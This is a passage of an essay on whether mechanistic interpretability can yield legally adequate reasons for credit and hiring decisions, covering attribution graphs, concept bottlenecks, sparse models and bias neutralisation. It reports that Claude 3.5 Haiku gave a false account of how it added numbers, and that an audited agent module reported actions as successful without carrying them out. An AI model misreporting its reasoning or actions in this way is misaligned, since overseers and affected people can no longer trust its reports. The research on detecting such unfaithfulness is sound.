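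The claim that circuits describe causes is the least controversial of the premises. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the field as one whose explanations must be causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) places such explanations among those meant for theorists rather than for various non-specialist audiences.

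But Williams and colleagues also distinguish two senses of "feature", which narrows the gap between causes and reasons. Researchers use the word both for a piece of internal activity, which philosophers call the vehicle, and for the property it represents, which they call the content. The vehicle has the causal effects, but if its content is "has missed payments", an analyst who describes the cause has very nearly stated a reason.

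Legal accountability then depends on whether analysts can reliably infer reasons from causes. The networks that researchers understand best are a fair place to test this.

### Adding numbers on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more, so 50 + 100 gives 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised those first and learned to get the rest right much later.

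A person would add the numbers and, if necessary, take away 113. The network turns each number into an angle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network stores the angle's sine and cosine. It combines the two numbers using identities from school trigonometry, such as:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)

For every possible answer c, the network then computes cos(w(a + b − c)). The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because the angle is then a whole number of turns.

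The network mainly uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, the correct answer, 37, scores 1, but 45 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14 make 112, almost a full turn of 113. At frequency 35, 45 scores −0.99. If all five frequencies counted equally, 37 would total 5 and 45 would total about 1.4.

The evidence for this account is strong. Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula that used only one of the five frequencies. Removing any one of the five from the output greatly increased the network's error, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When Nanda and colleagues removed every frequency except those five, the error fell by 70%.

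If someone asks why the network answered 37, the faithful reply is that five waves peak together at 37. A mathematician could find a justification in this, since the identities hold for all numbers and the method is sound. But someone who expected to hear "150 minus 113" would have nothing to check. For example, the network's stored information about the number 50 includes a cosine of 0.34 at frequency 14, which nobody uses for anything else.

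*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same kind of trigonometry in an image-generating model that learned to add numbers shown as pictures. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that different training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms for the same sums. Analysts have also disagreed about a single mechanism, as they did over the networks that multiply reorderings.

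*The Discrete-Log Clock* (June 2026) found that a network multiplying on the clock face converts each number into a discrete logarithm and adds the logarithms. On a clock with seven hours, for example, 3² comes to 2 and 3⁴ comes to 4. Multiplying 2 by 4 therefore means adding the exponents to get 6, and 3⁶ comes to 1, as does 2 × 4. Researchers had thought that networks used a less interpretable method, because their analysis showed a jumble of every frequency at once. The paper attributes the jumble to their use of a mathematical tool designed for addition.

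A mechanism that looks impossible to understand may only need a better description. But describing this one with discrete logarithms mainly helped mathematicians, and people who don't know logarithms will find it hardly clearer than the original jumble.

### How an attribution graph works

Large language models need a different method. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed one at the AI company Anthropic that shows which features influenced one another while a model produced a single word. The result is an attribution graph. To make one, the analyst:

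1. trains a transcoder, a substitute for the model's ordinary layers that predicts each layer's output from its input using a small number of active features
2. runs the substitute on one prompt, adding "error nodes" for whatever the features fail to reproduce
3. calculates each feature's contribution to each later feature by multiplying its activation by the weight between them
4. removes the connections that matter least, groups similar features and labels the groups
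5. tests the graph by changing those features in the original model

The loan network's graph is small enough to put into words, and it is easy to turn into reasons because every path starts from a named fact about the applicant. For the refused applicant, three missed payments contribute 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 to neuron B, and her postcode contributes 0.5. Her income contributes 1.4 to neuron A, and her year at the address contributes 0.4. Neuron B takes 2.3 off the score and neuron A adds 1.2, with the constants making up the rest.

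Graphs for real models are far less convenient. After pruning, they often still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Ameisen and colleagues also describe several things that their graphs leave out:

- **Attention.** The method takes as given which earlier words the model draws on. When a model picked 1945 from three possible years for the end of the Second World War, the graph led back to the chosen option but not to how the model knew it was correct.
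- **Unexplained activity.** When a user scrambled the letters of a request for malware, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from.
- **Silent features.** The graph includes only active features, although a model may give an answer because something switched a feature off.
- **The original mechanism.** The substitute can reach the same result by another route. Its predictions about interventions become much less accurate as the effects pass through more layers.

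*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. The team got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. A researcher can choose to publish only the successful cases, but a lender owes an explanation to everyone it refuses.

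Later methods have not removed the basic difficulty. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) draws attribution graphs between pieces of a model's weights, but acknowledges that nobody could calculate the model's output from such a graph alone. It describes a full explanation as an algorithm that someone could run from start to finish.

The feature labels are another weak point. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ADAG* that all earlier circuit tracing relied on people's ad hoc interpretations of each feature. Their system groups features by what activates them and what they affect, then has a language model write and score the descriptions. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) also automates the labelling. Automation saves a great deal of work, but somebody still has to check the labels.

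### How a model added 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 to get 95. The model used parallel paths. On one, features for the final digits activated a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which led to a total ending in 5. On a rougher path, a feature for adding numbers near 36 and 60 led to a feature for totals near 92. The paths combined to give 95.

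The researchers tested this by pushing features below zero in the original model. When they suppressed the feature for a first number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98. The features for a total near 92 hardly changed, so the rough path was still working. Suppressing the feature for the final 9 produced 91, which has no obvious explanation. The researchers warn against reading too much into the particular wrong answers.

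Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. When they traced the answer within that conversation, they found the same parallel paths as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and separately learned to add.

The model's reply is a valid justification, because carrying the 1 proves that the answer is 95, but it is false as an account of how the model reached that answer. The model actually combined a rough total of 92 with a final digit of 5, which points to 95 but does not prove it. With the same final digit, a rough total of 89 would have pointed to 85.

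A person could give part of this mechanism as a reason. Most people have memorised that 6 + 9 ends in 5, and combining "about 92" with "ends in 5" is a reasonable way to reach 95. But no step in the graph is an estimate that a person would make and could defend. Someone who rounds 59 to 60 and adds 36 gets 96, not 92. The features respond to overlapping ranges of numbers, which researchers labelled "near 36", "near 60" and "near 92".

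If a lender asked a language model to explain its own credit decisions, the letters it sent to applicants could easily resemble the reply about carrying. They would describe a familiar procedure, and applicants would probably find them convincing, but they would not satisfy *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* if the model had done something else. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses circuit tracing to look for mismatches between a model's written reasoning and its internal computation.

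Arithmetic was also a favourable test for the labels, because Ameisen and colleagues could check each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. This exposed numerous mistakes they had made when labelling from ordinary text. For instance, they had taken a feature for adding 6 and 9 to be a feature for totals ending in 5. A feature labelled "financial difficulty" has no complete list of cases on which to check it.

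### Thousands of small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already studied arithmetic in four other language models, neuron by neuron. Their main example is how Llama3-8B solves 226 − 68. The circuit they found had a faithfulness score of 0.96, averaged over addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They needed only about 200 of its neurons in each of the 16 later layers, or about 3,200 for each operation.

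An automatic test matched 91% of these neurons to at least one simple rule. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when a number falls in a certain range. Many small increases add up to give 158 the highest score. The researchers call this collection of rules a "bag of heuristics".

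To test whether the rules mattered, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on problems that fitted the rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other problems. Most answers stayed correct because each problem fits several rules.

This mechanism fails to translate for almost the opposite reason to the circle. A rule such as "the first number is even" is easy to understand, but the full answer to "why 158?" is a list of hundreds or thousands of such rules, and the model could often lose any one of them and still give the same answer. A list that long would be useless in a refusal notice. The most informative rules also nearly restate the answer. Saying that the result lies between 150 and 180 is like telling an applicant that she resembles people whom the lender refuses.

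Someone contesting a wrong answer would fare no better. Nikankin and colleagues found that the problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, although they had expected that it might fail on problems covered by too few rules. The neurons' combined push towards the right answer was just slightly weaker on the problems it got wrong. If a credit model made a mistake in this way, the lender might be unable to identify any particular fault.

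The rules may also be readable partly because of how researchers chose to describe them. Nikankin and colleagues defined the categories themselves and warn that researchers often impose human abstractions on models. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) describes addition in three mid-sized language models quite differently, as rotation along a helix, a circle that also climbs as the numbers grow.

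That comparison makes the circle look less strange, because decimal digits, which most people learn at school, work in a similar way. The last digit of a number is its position on a clock with ten hours.

### From Dallas to Austin

The same tracing method has also produced explanations that anyone can follow. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model completed it with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for saying a capital and led to "Austin".

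The interventions gave the results this account predicts. Suppressing the Dallas features made the model output other state capitals, and suppressing the features for saying a capital made it output words that weren't capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found using a sentence about Oakland, the model output "Sacramento".

The cause translates directly into a reason: the answer is Austin because Dallas is in Texas and Austin is the capital of Texas. This reason justifies the answer, and a sceptic can check both steps in an atlas. But it leaves out part of the cause, because the graph also contains connections from Dallas to Austin that bypass Texas. Someone who relied only on the two-step account might be surprised if the model still said "Austin" when the Texas step had failed.

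A medical example is closer to the decisions that the law regulates. The researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, pain in the upper right abdomen and raised liver enzymes, and asked the model which other symptom to check for. It suggested disturbed vision. Features for pregnancy and blood pressure had activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the description didn't contain the word. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model suggested checking for loss of appetite instead, which would fit a gallbladder problem. A doctor could accept or dispute each step in that chain.

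In another example, a man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. The graph contained features for heart failure and for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Doctors use both terms, but the features for acute coronary syndrome received only weak input from the man's symptoms. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model was weighing one condition against the other. A familiar label therefore isn't enough if nobody can connect it to the facts of the case.

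### Quantities that people already use

The table compares what each network computed on the way to its answer.

| Task | Intermediate quantities | How someone could check them without the network |
|---|---|---|
| 50 + 100 on a 113-hour clock | Sines and cosines at five frequencies | With trigonometry, but they have no everyday meaning |
| 36 + 59 | A last digit of 5 and a total "near 92" | By simple arithmetic for the digit; the range has no exact value |
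| 226 − 68 | Thousands of rules about ranges and digits | Easily one at a time, hardly all together |
| Capital of Dallas's state | Texas | In an atlas |
| Pregnant patient | Preeclampsia | By medical examination |

The successes differ from the failures mainly in whether people already use the intermediate quantities. People already have names for Texas, ways to check it and beliefs about what follows from it, and an analyst who finds it inside a network can use all of these. Nobody has a use for the cosine of 50 at frequency 14, so an analyst who finds it has to explain what it means as well as measure it. There must also be few enough quantities for a person to take in, as the bag of heuristics shows.

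The test applies to what a feature represents, whatever arithmetic produces it. Suppose a credit model places the days of the month around a circle, stores their sines and cosines, and lowers a customer's score because her cash withdrawals cluster at one angle. The mathematics is nearly the same as in the network with 113 hours, but here the angle stands for the days just before payday. The lender can write in a letter that her withdrawals cluster on those days, and the customer can check this against her bank statement.

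Unfamiliar quantities can also become familiar. Most borrowers have to learn what a debt-to-income ratio is, but once a lender has defined it, they can calculate their own and dispute the lender's figure. A lender could try to do the same for a new quantity it discovers in a network. It would need a definition that applicants can apply to their own records, and evidence that the defined quantity matches what the network uses.

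Williams and colleagues reject the idea that a network has one true division into parts and recommend choosing divisions that serve the purpose at hand. A lender could therefore look for a faithful description that uses familiar quantities. A second attempt can succeed where the first failed, as it did with the multiplication network, but the lender would still have to test the new description against its own network.

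None of this provides a general rule for turning causes into reasons. In each successful case, researchers recognised a quantity because they already knew geography or medicine. A weaker version of the argument against circuits therefore still holds. A faithful circuit does not satisfy the duty by itself, but it can lead to a reason when its steps correspond to facts the person can check.

Justifying a decision remains harder. SmarterArticles reports that three researchers in Germany have shown that, for mathematical reasons, people cannot use the most popular explanation methods to find out whether a decision about them was wrong. It also quotes a Polish legal scholar who calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". That seems too harsh for a letter that lets an applicant discover that two of her missed payments were the bank's own error, but it is fair for an explanation that cites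 the postcode, because the lender would still have to justify using it.

In all these examples, training determined the intermediate quantities, and researchers had to find out afterwards what they were. The designers of a credit model could instead choose quantities that people already use and make the network compute its output from them.

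## Networks built in readable stages

Lenders scored loans in stages long before they used neural networks. The FICO score, a standard American credit score, combines five weighted groups of data. A borrower's record of paying on time counts for 35% of the score and the size of her debts for 30%. How long she has used credit counts for 15%, while recently opened accounts and the variety of her loans and cards count for 10% each. In 2018 the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), which created the score, challenged researchers to build an explainable model of credit risk. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) responded with *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*. Their model looks like a small neural network, but the team decided in advance what each stage would represent.

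### Ten subscores

FICO supplied data on about 10,000 applications for home equity credit. Each came with 23 facts from the homeowner's credit file and a record of whether she had fallen at least 90 days behind within two years. The team sorted the facts into ten groups of one to four. The group "trade open time", for example, contains the age of the oldest account, the age of the newest and the average age. The model then works in three steps:

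1. It gives each fact points according to the range it falls in. One fact is a general risk rating, where higher is better. A rating below 64 adds 1.799 points, and a rating of 81 or more takes off 1.094. For facts like this, the team constrained training so that a better value could never raise the risk.
2. It adds up each group's points and a constant, and converts the total into a probability of default. This is the group's subscore.
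3. It multiplies each subscore by a weight, adds the results and another constant, and converts the total into the final risk.

The conversion is the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose the lender from the earlier examples builds a model of this kind that doesn't use postcodes. The point values here are invented. Every subscore starts at −1 point. The refused applicant has three missed payments, one year at her address and an income of 28,000.

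| Subscore | Rule for adding points | Her points | Subscore | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | +1 for any missed payment, +1 more for three or more | 1 | 0.73 | 4 | 2.92 |
| Residence | +1 for less than two years at the address | 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Income | +1 for less than 30,000 a year | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |

The contributions add up to 4.42. Adding the final constant of −3.8 gives 0.62, which converts to a risk of 65%, and the lender refuses anyone above 50%. Payment record contributes most, and its points come from her missed payments, so missed payments are the first reason for the refusal. With one missed payment instead of three, her risk would be 43% and she would get the loan.

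The team's own example is an applicant called "Demo 1", whose risk is 95.2%. The two largest contributions come from delinquency (1.973) and trade open time (1.947). The model lists two reasons from each:

- worst delinquency in the last 12 months is 6 or less
- share of accounts never delinquent is 95% or less
- average age of accounts is 48 months or less
- average age of accounts is 69 months or less

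This is close to what an adverse action notice needs, but a lender should edit it before using it. The first item is a code that the applicant would not understand. The last two are one fact counted twice, because every account file younger than 48 months is also younger than 69 months.

The ranking method also has a flaw, because it could put "payment record" first for someone who has never missed a payment. In the small model, a spotless payment record still contributes 4 × 0.27 = 1.08, more than the 1.00 from a recent move. The lender could avoid this by subtracting what each subscore contributes for a typical approved applicant.

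The team reported its full accuracy results in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021). On applicants held back from training, the model was right 73.8% of the time. XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, was right 73.2% of the time, and the best neural network 73.1%. These gaps are much smaller than the variation between test samples. The other models also used the ranges the team had devised. With the raw numbers instead, XGBoost was right 70.9% of the time.

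A version that added up all the points without subscores scored 73.6%. The stages therefore did not reduce accuracy and hardly improved it. Their benefit is that people can follow them. The result rests mainly on one unusual group of borrowers, about half of whom defaulted, and on comparisons with rival methods from 2021.

### Rudin's argument and its limits

One member of the team, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, is a prominent critic of explaining black boxes, which are models too complex for people to follow. She and her co-authors argue that a separate explanation of such a model is sometimes wrong unless it matches the model everywhere. It can predict the right outcome but misdescribe the calculation. One applicant can be told "too many accounts open" when the same model approved someone else with just as many. Even a true explanation can leave out the most important thing. If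 a readable model is equally accurate, a lender has no good reason to accept these risks.

The 2021 paper gives an example of a problem borrowers face. A credit agency can praise someone for using little of her credit and, in the same report, warn her that she has too few accounts. She can't tell whether opening another account would help, because she can't see how the two facts combine.

The team did add simplified explanations to its own model, but required them to have no exceptions among past cases. In one example, the model predicted high risk for all 700 people who had a risk rating below 63 and were using more than 73% of their revolving credit. Nobody in that group got a better prediction, which addresses the complaint about inconsistency. But changing either fact might not have improved the prediction for a particular applicant.

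Chen, Lin and colleagues acknowledged a commercial obstacle. They suspected that their work had served FICO's customers better than it had served FICO, which might prefer a secret formula.

The more serious limit is that the argument depends on inputs that already mean something. They expected a readable model to do as well as the others because all 23 facts were of this kind. A pixel in an X-ray means nothing by itself, and neither does a single card payment among hundreds. For images, text and transaction histories, a model has to work out the meaningful quantities before it can weigh them, and large networks are better at this. Rudin's argument is therefore strong against the lender with four inputs but much weaker against Nubank, unless somebody can make a network produce those quantities on demand.

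### Predicting the concepts first

A concept bottleneck model is an attempt to do that. One network looks at the raw input and scores a list of concepts that people have named, and a second network makes the decision from those scores:

Concept scores = g(input)

Decision = f(concept scores)

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tested the idea on grading arthritis from 36,369 knee X-rays, using clinical signs as the concepts, and on telling apart 200 species of bird, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. The models were about as accurate as ordinary networks.

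This design is useful to anyone who must hear objections. A radiologist who sees that the model missed a bone spur can correct that score, and the second network will revise the grade. A bank could build a model that scores transactions for "missed payments" and "irregular income" and bases its decision on those scores. An applicant who proved that a payment was never missed could have the score corrected and the decision rerun.

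However, somebody has to choose the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a model that must recognise reptiles but has no concept for scales. Other systems generate the list of concepts automatically, but they still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, which suggests that the lists are incomplete.

### What else a concept score can carry

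Leakage occurs when a concept's score contains information beyond what its name describes. Suppose the bank's model gives "missed payments" a score from 0 to 1. Two applicants have both missed payments. One lives in a district with many defaults and scores 0.97, and the other lives elsewhere and scores 0.91. Both scores are correct, since both are close to 1. But if the second network has learned to refuse applicants who score above 0.95, the two get different decisions because of where they live. Training encourages this whenever the district helps to predict repayment.

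An experiment from *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), which *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes, makes leakage easy to detect. The model had to judge whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, but it had only two concepts: whether the digit was a 3 and whether it was a 4. Someone who knew both facts perfectly would be right about every 3 and 4 and would have to guess on the other eight digits. If all digits are equally common, the best possible accuracy is:

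0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as accuracy above such a ceiling. If the ceiling were 60%, a model that got 75% right would have a leakage of 15 percentage points. The researchers found leakage. A blurred 5 may look a little more like a 3 than a 6 does, so even a low score for "3" carries some information about which digit the image shows.

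*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares leakage in four designs, each trained once. Its two measures of leakage are how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than its true value would, and how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than their true values would.

| Design | Extra information about the answer | Extra information about other concepts |
|---|---|---|
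| Standard: one score per concept | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Embedding: a list of numbers per concept | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic: a range of possible values per concept | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based: rates how well concepts and answers fit together | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The energy-based design may be the worst for a lender, even though its leakage is close to zero. Its leakage is low because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concept scores are not the reasons for its answer. An inspector who asked only for the leakage figures would prefer this design, although it is the only one in the table that bypasses its own stages.

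*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains that the simplest remedy is to round every score to yes or no before passing it to the second network. The two applicants above would then both count as "yes" and get the same decision. Rounding helps, but *Promises and Pitfalls* reports that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount about the input. Ten of them allow 1,024 combinations, enough to distinguish many districts.

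Espinosa Zarlenga thinks researchers are wrong to treat all leakage as a defect. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage has to ignore useful information and becomes less accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes permitting leakage but training the model to give good answers when a person has set every concept to its true value, so that corrections would still work.

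This seems right for a bird guide, but a lender would still not meet its duty to give reasons, because the model would be using information that none of its named concepts describes. If that information was a principal reason for the refusal, a notice based on the concept scores would omit it. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts concerns about fairness and shortcuts as legitimate but regards them as problems of neural networks in general. That is reasonable, but a lender would probably have chosen a bottleneck to avoid those problems.

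### Forcing most connections to zero

Designers can also make a network easier to read without choosing its concepts. Gao and colleagues, who found the quotation-mark circuit, did this at OpenAI in November 2025. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Across 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models of similar ability.

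A second circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 connections, determines whether the model ends a Python list with one closing bracket or two. One channel marks opening brackets, an attention head averages that signal over the preceding text, and a later head outputs two brackets if the average is high enough. Because the average would shrink as the text got longer, the researchers predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. The model did fail on them, as did ordinary models of similar ability. A supervisor would find this more useful than a label because it identifies cases in which the system will go wrong.

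The components still have other functions. The channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so the description "marks opening brackets" fits what they do in this task but perhaps not in others.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever match the strongest models. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that keeping sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult.

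Two newer studies measure how much of a sparse model people can read. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed single weights from OpenAI's sparse model and recorded where its predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight mattered. To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, then only where it didn't. For 37% of the weights they sampled, a rule passed on the text used to write it. Only 15% had a rule that held up reliably on new text, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary model.

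In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. Their model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each of five layers, but only eight per layer are active at each word. When a sentence says that Jack was hungry and "went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. Eleven neurons, including one that responds to hunger, are enough to reproduce at least 95% of that probability. For 15 other predictions, the median circuit had 12 neurons. The drawback seems milder than with sparse weights. The researchers estimate that cutting the active neurons from 64 to eight requires layers about 2.3 times as wide. It is unknown whether this holds for anything harder than children's stories.

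A small circuit in a sparse model can still misrepresent how the model works. The LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, from February 2026, describes a replication of OpenAI's work. The author confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, then tested the circuit search on a nonsensical task in which the right word was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, compared with about ten nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". The search could therefore build a mechanism for a behaviour the model had not been trained to perform.

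Some nodes also changed their meaning. In one circuit, a node detected whether the first person mentioned in the sentence was female and made the matching pronoun more or less likely. In the full model, the same node's activity at that point did not depend on the first person mentioned. An analyst who labeled the node after studying only the circuit would have been wrong about what it does in the full model. The author attributes the problem to the search method, not to sparse training. The author also mostly used zero ablation, whereas OpenAI had used averages, and this may have worsened the problem.

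### Twenty-five names in one program

The most extreme gap between names and functions comes from an agent, which is ordinary software that surrounds a language model with tools and other code so that it can carry out tasks. *Real Computation or Merely Naming?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited the agent in October. Its documentation listed 25 modules with names such as "causal reasoning", "theory of mind" and "global workspace". These modules are human-written code rather than parts of a neural network, so anyone could have checked them by reading the code.

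For each module the auditors asked what it computes, what kind of computation that is, whether the value reaches any output, and what side effects it has. In 18 modules the value never reached any output. The other seven fell short in different ways:

- Four reached the output only as decoration, such as a text prefix, or as data that nothing used.
- One did a real calculation and discarded the result.
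- One reported that its actions had succeeded without carrying them out.
- One sent a request to the language model but left out the seven results it had just computed.

None of the seven influenced what the program did next.

The auditors then wrote down predictions for 11 modules and ran experiments on them. The causal reasoning module got the direction of cause and effect right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. When the auditors gave the global workspace 200 different sets of contents, it returned the same "consciousness score", 0.3867, every time. The auditors had used language models to read the code, and no experiment contradicted the verdicts from that reading. The verdicts on the other 14 modules are based on the reading alone.

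Two repairs show that the auditors could distinguish a module whose mechanism was disconnected from one that lacked the mechanism its name described. The planning module solved one of 36 test problems as shipped and all 36 after the auditors fixed five faults. Reconnecting a discarded calculation in another module cut its error by 52%, but the causal reasoning module had no mechanism to reconnect.

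This is one badly built program, so it is little evidence of how common the problem is. But a lender could easily have the same fault in a system it uses to refuse applicants. Suppose its software includes an "affordability check" that works correctly and writes its result to a log, but has no effect on the decision. A letter telling a refused applicant that she failed the check would be true but would give her a false reason for the refusal. In the EU, a supervisor could catch this by looking in the technical documentation to see where the result goes.

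### Testing a stage that already has a name

A stage's name is evidence of what its designers intended it to do. In the additive credit model, the wiring also guarantees that only the facts in the delinquency group can affect the delinquency subscore. A concept bottleneck lacks this guarantee because the whole input feeds every concept. Designed stages are therefore subject to the same conditions for a valid division of a network as discovered ones, such as specialisation and selective damage.

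Suppose a bank says that one stage of its transaction model measures missed payments. It should be able to show the results of five tests:

1. **Accuracy.** Compare the stage's score with the bank's own records, separately for each group of applicants.
2. **Irrelevant changes.** Alter transactions that have nothing to do with missed payments, such as which local shops a customer uses. The score should stay the same.
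3. **True values.** Replace the score with the recorded fact. If the score was already correct to the nearest yes or no and the decision still changes, something else was travelling with it.
4. **Influence.** Change the score and see whether the final risk moves. The global workspace would fail an equivalent test.
5. **Bypasses.** Hold every named stage fixed and change the rest of the input. If the risk moves, the model has reasons that are not on the list.

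The additive model passes the second and fifth tests by construction. The energy-based bottleneck had the best leakage figures of the four, but the fifth test would reveal its weakness.

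## What component findings can establish

A bank that runs these tests on its missed-payments stage will have evidence for some statements about its model but not others. Lenders, employers and regulators mostly want component findings to support one of four claims. All four are narrower than "We understand the network", which is too vague to check, and each needs a different experiment.

| Claim | Intervention needed | Error that matters most | Who could rely on the result |
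|---|---|---|---|
| A trait such as race influenced decisions | Neutralise the trait inside the network, and random directions for comparison | Clearing a model that still uses the trait | The employer or lender, a supervisor, a court |
| A stated reason was, or was not, used | Change the fact behind the reason, alone and together with other facts | Giving someone a false reason | The person affected, if the reason is a fact she can check |
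| The system's general logic is as documented | Replace each stage's value in many cases, including cases near the cut-off | Missing a group for whom the logic differs | A supervisor |
| A mechanism is absent | Search for it with a method that has found planted examples | Missing a mechanism that is there | Nobody, unless the search has a known detection rate |

### Whether a trait influenced decisions

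In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models screen 111 real résumés for interviews. They changed the names so that the same candidate appeared to be Black or White, male or female, and told the models not to discriminate. When the prompt gave little context, the instruction worked, and interview rates were nearly equal across groups. The gap grew to as much as 12 percentage points when the researchers added ordinary details, such as the company's name and culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The models consistently favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

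Finding this gap required no access to the models' components. To remove it, the researchers worked inside four open models:

1. They ran each model on invented scenarios that differed in race or gender, and averaged its activity for each group at every layer.
2. They took the difference between the two averages, rescaled it, and treated it as the direction for that trait.
3. They found the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
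4. While the model read a real résumé, they moved its activity to the midpoint and left the other directions alone.

If v is the activity, u is a direction of length 1 and b is the midpoint, then:

New activity = v − (v·u − b) × u

Here v·u is how far the activity lies along the direction. Suppose a layer has two numbers, the direction is (1, 0), and the groups average 3 and 1 along it, so the midpoint is 2. An activity of (3.4, 5) becomes (2, 5). Every candidate's first number is now 2, while the second, which might represent work experience, stays the same.

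The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most tests and less than 2.5 points in all of them. It lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. Using zero instead of the midpoint was much more harmful, and in early trials it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. An analyst who had tried only that version might have mistaken this damage for evidence that the models needed race to judge a résumé.

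The researchers also tested résumés that signalled race only through membership of a college's alumni group. Two of the colleges were historically Black and two were mostly White. The models again preferred candidates from the Black colleges, but colleges also differ in prestige and region, so this result alone can't show that race was responsible. Neutralising the race direction, which the researchers had derived from unrelated scenarios, removed most of the preference. This internal evidence helps to establish whether race was responsible, although the direction may also capture other things that correlate with race.

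A finding that removing part of a model narrows a gap between groups needs a control, because any damage to the model might narrow the gap. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) includes one, in which random directions were removed from three language models. This barely changed the difference between groups in how often the models correctly identified positive cases, whereas removing directions related to the trait that defines the groups reduced it.

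A change in outcomes is stronger evidence than the absence of one. If neutralising a trait in a hiring model changes who gets an interview and random edits don't, the trait very probably had an influence. If nothing changes, the trait may still have had an influence, because the analyst may have removed too little of it or other components may have compensated. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) warns that too little erasure can give a false sense of protection, and that even successful erasure doesn't guarantee fairness, because the trait may be entangled with information the task needs.

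These findings are also about groups, so a rejected candidate who wants to know whether her own name mattered would learn more from having her résumé rerun under another name.

Banks have started to explore the same tools. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2025) present what they believe is the first use of mechanistic interpretability in finance. Both work at Barclays, although the paper does not represent the bank's views. They apply patching to GPT-2 models and sparse autoencoders to Gemma, for uses including trading, sentiment analysis and bias detection. They look for credit risk and bias using features labelled by another AI model. In the October podcast *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026) interview the two about their method for monitoring AI with such techniques.

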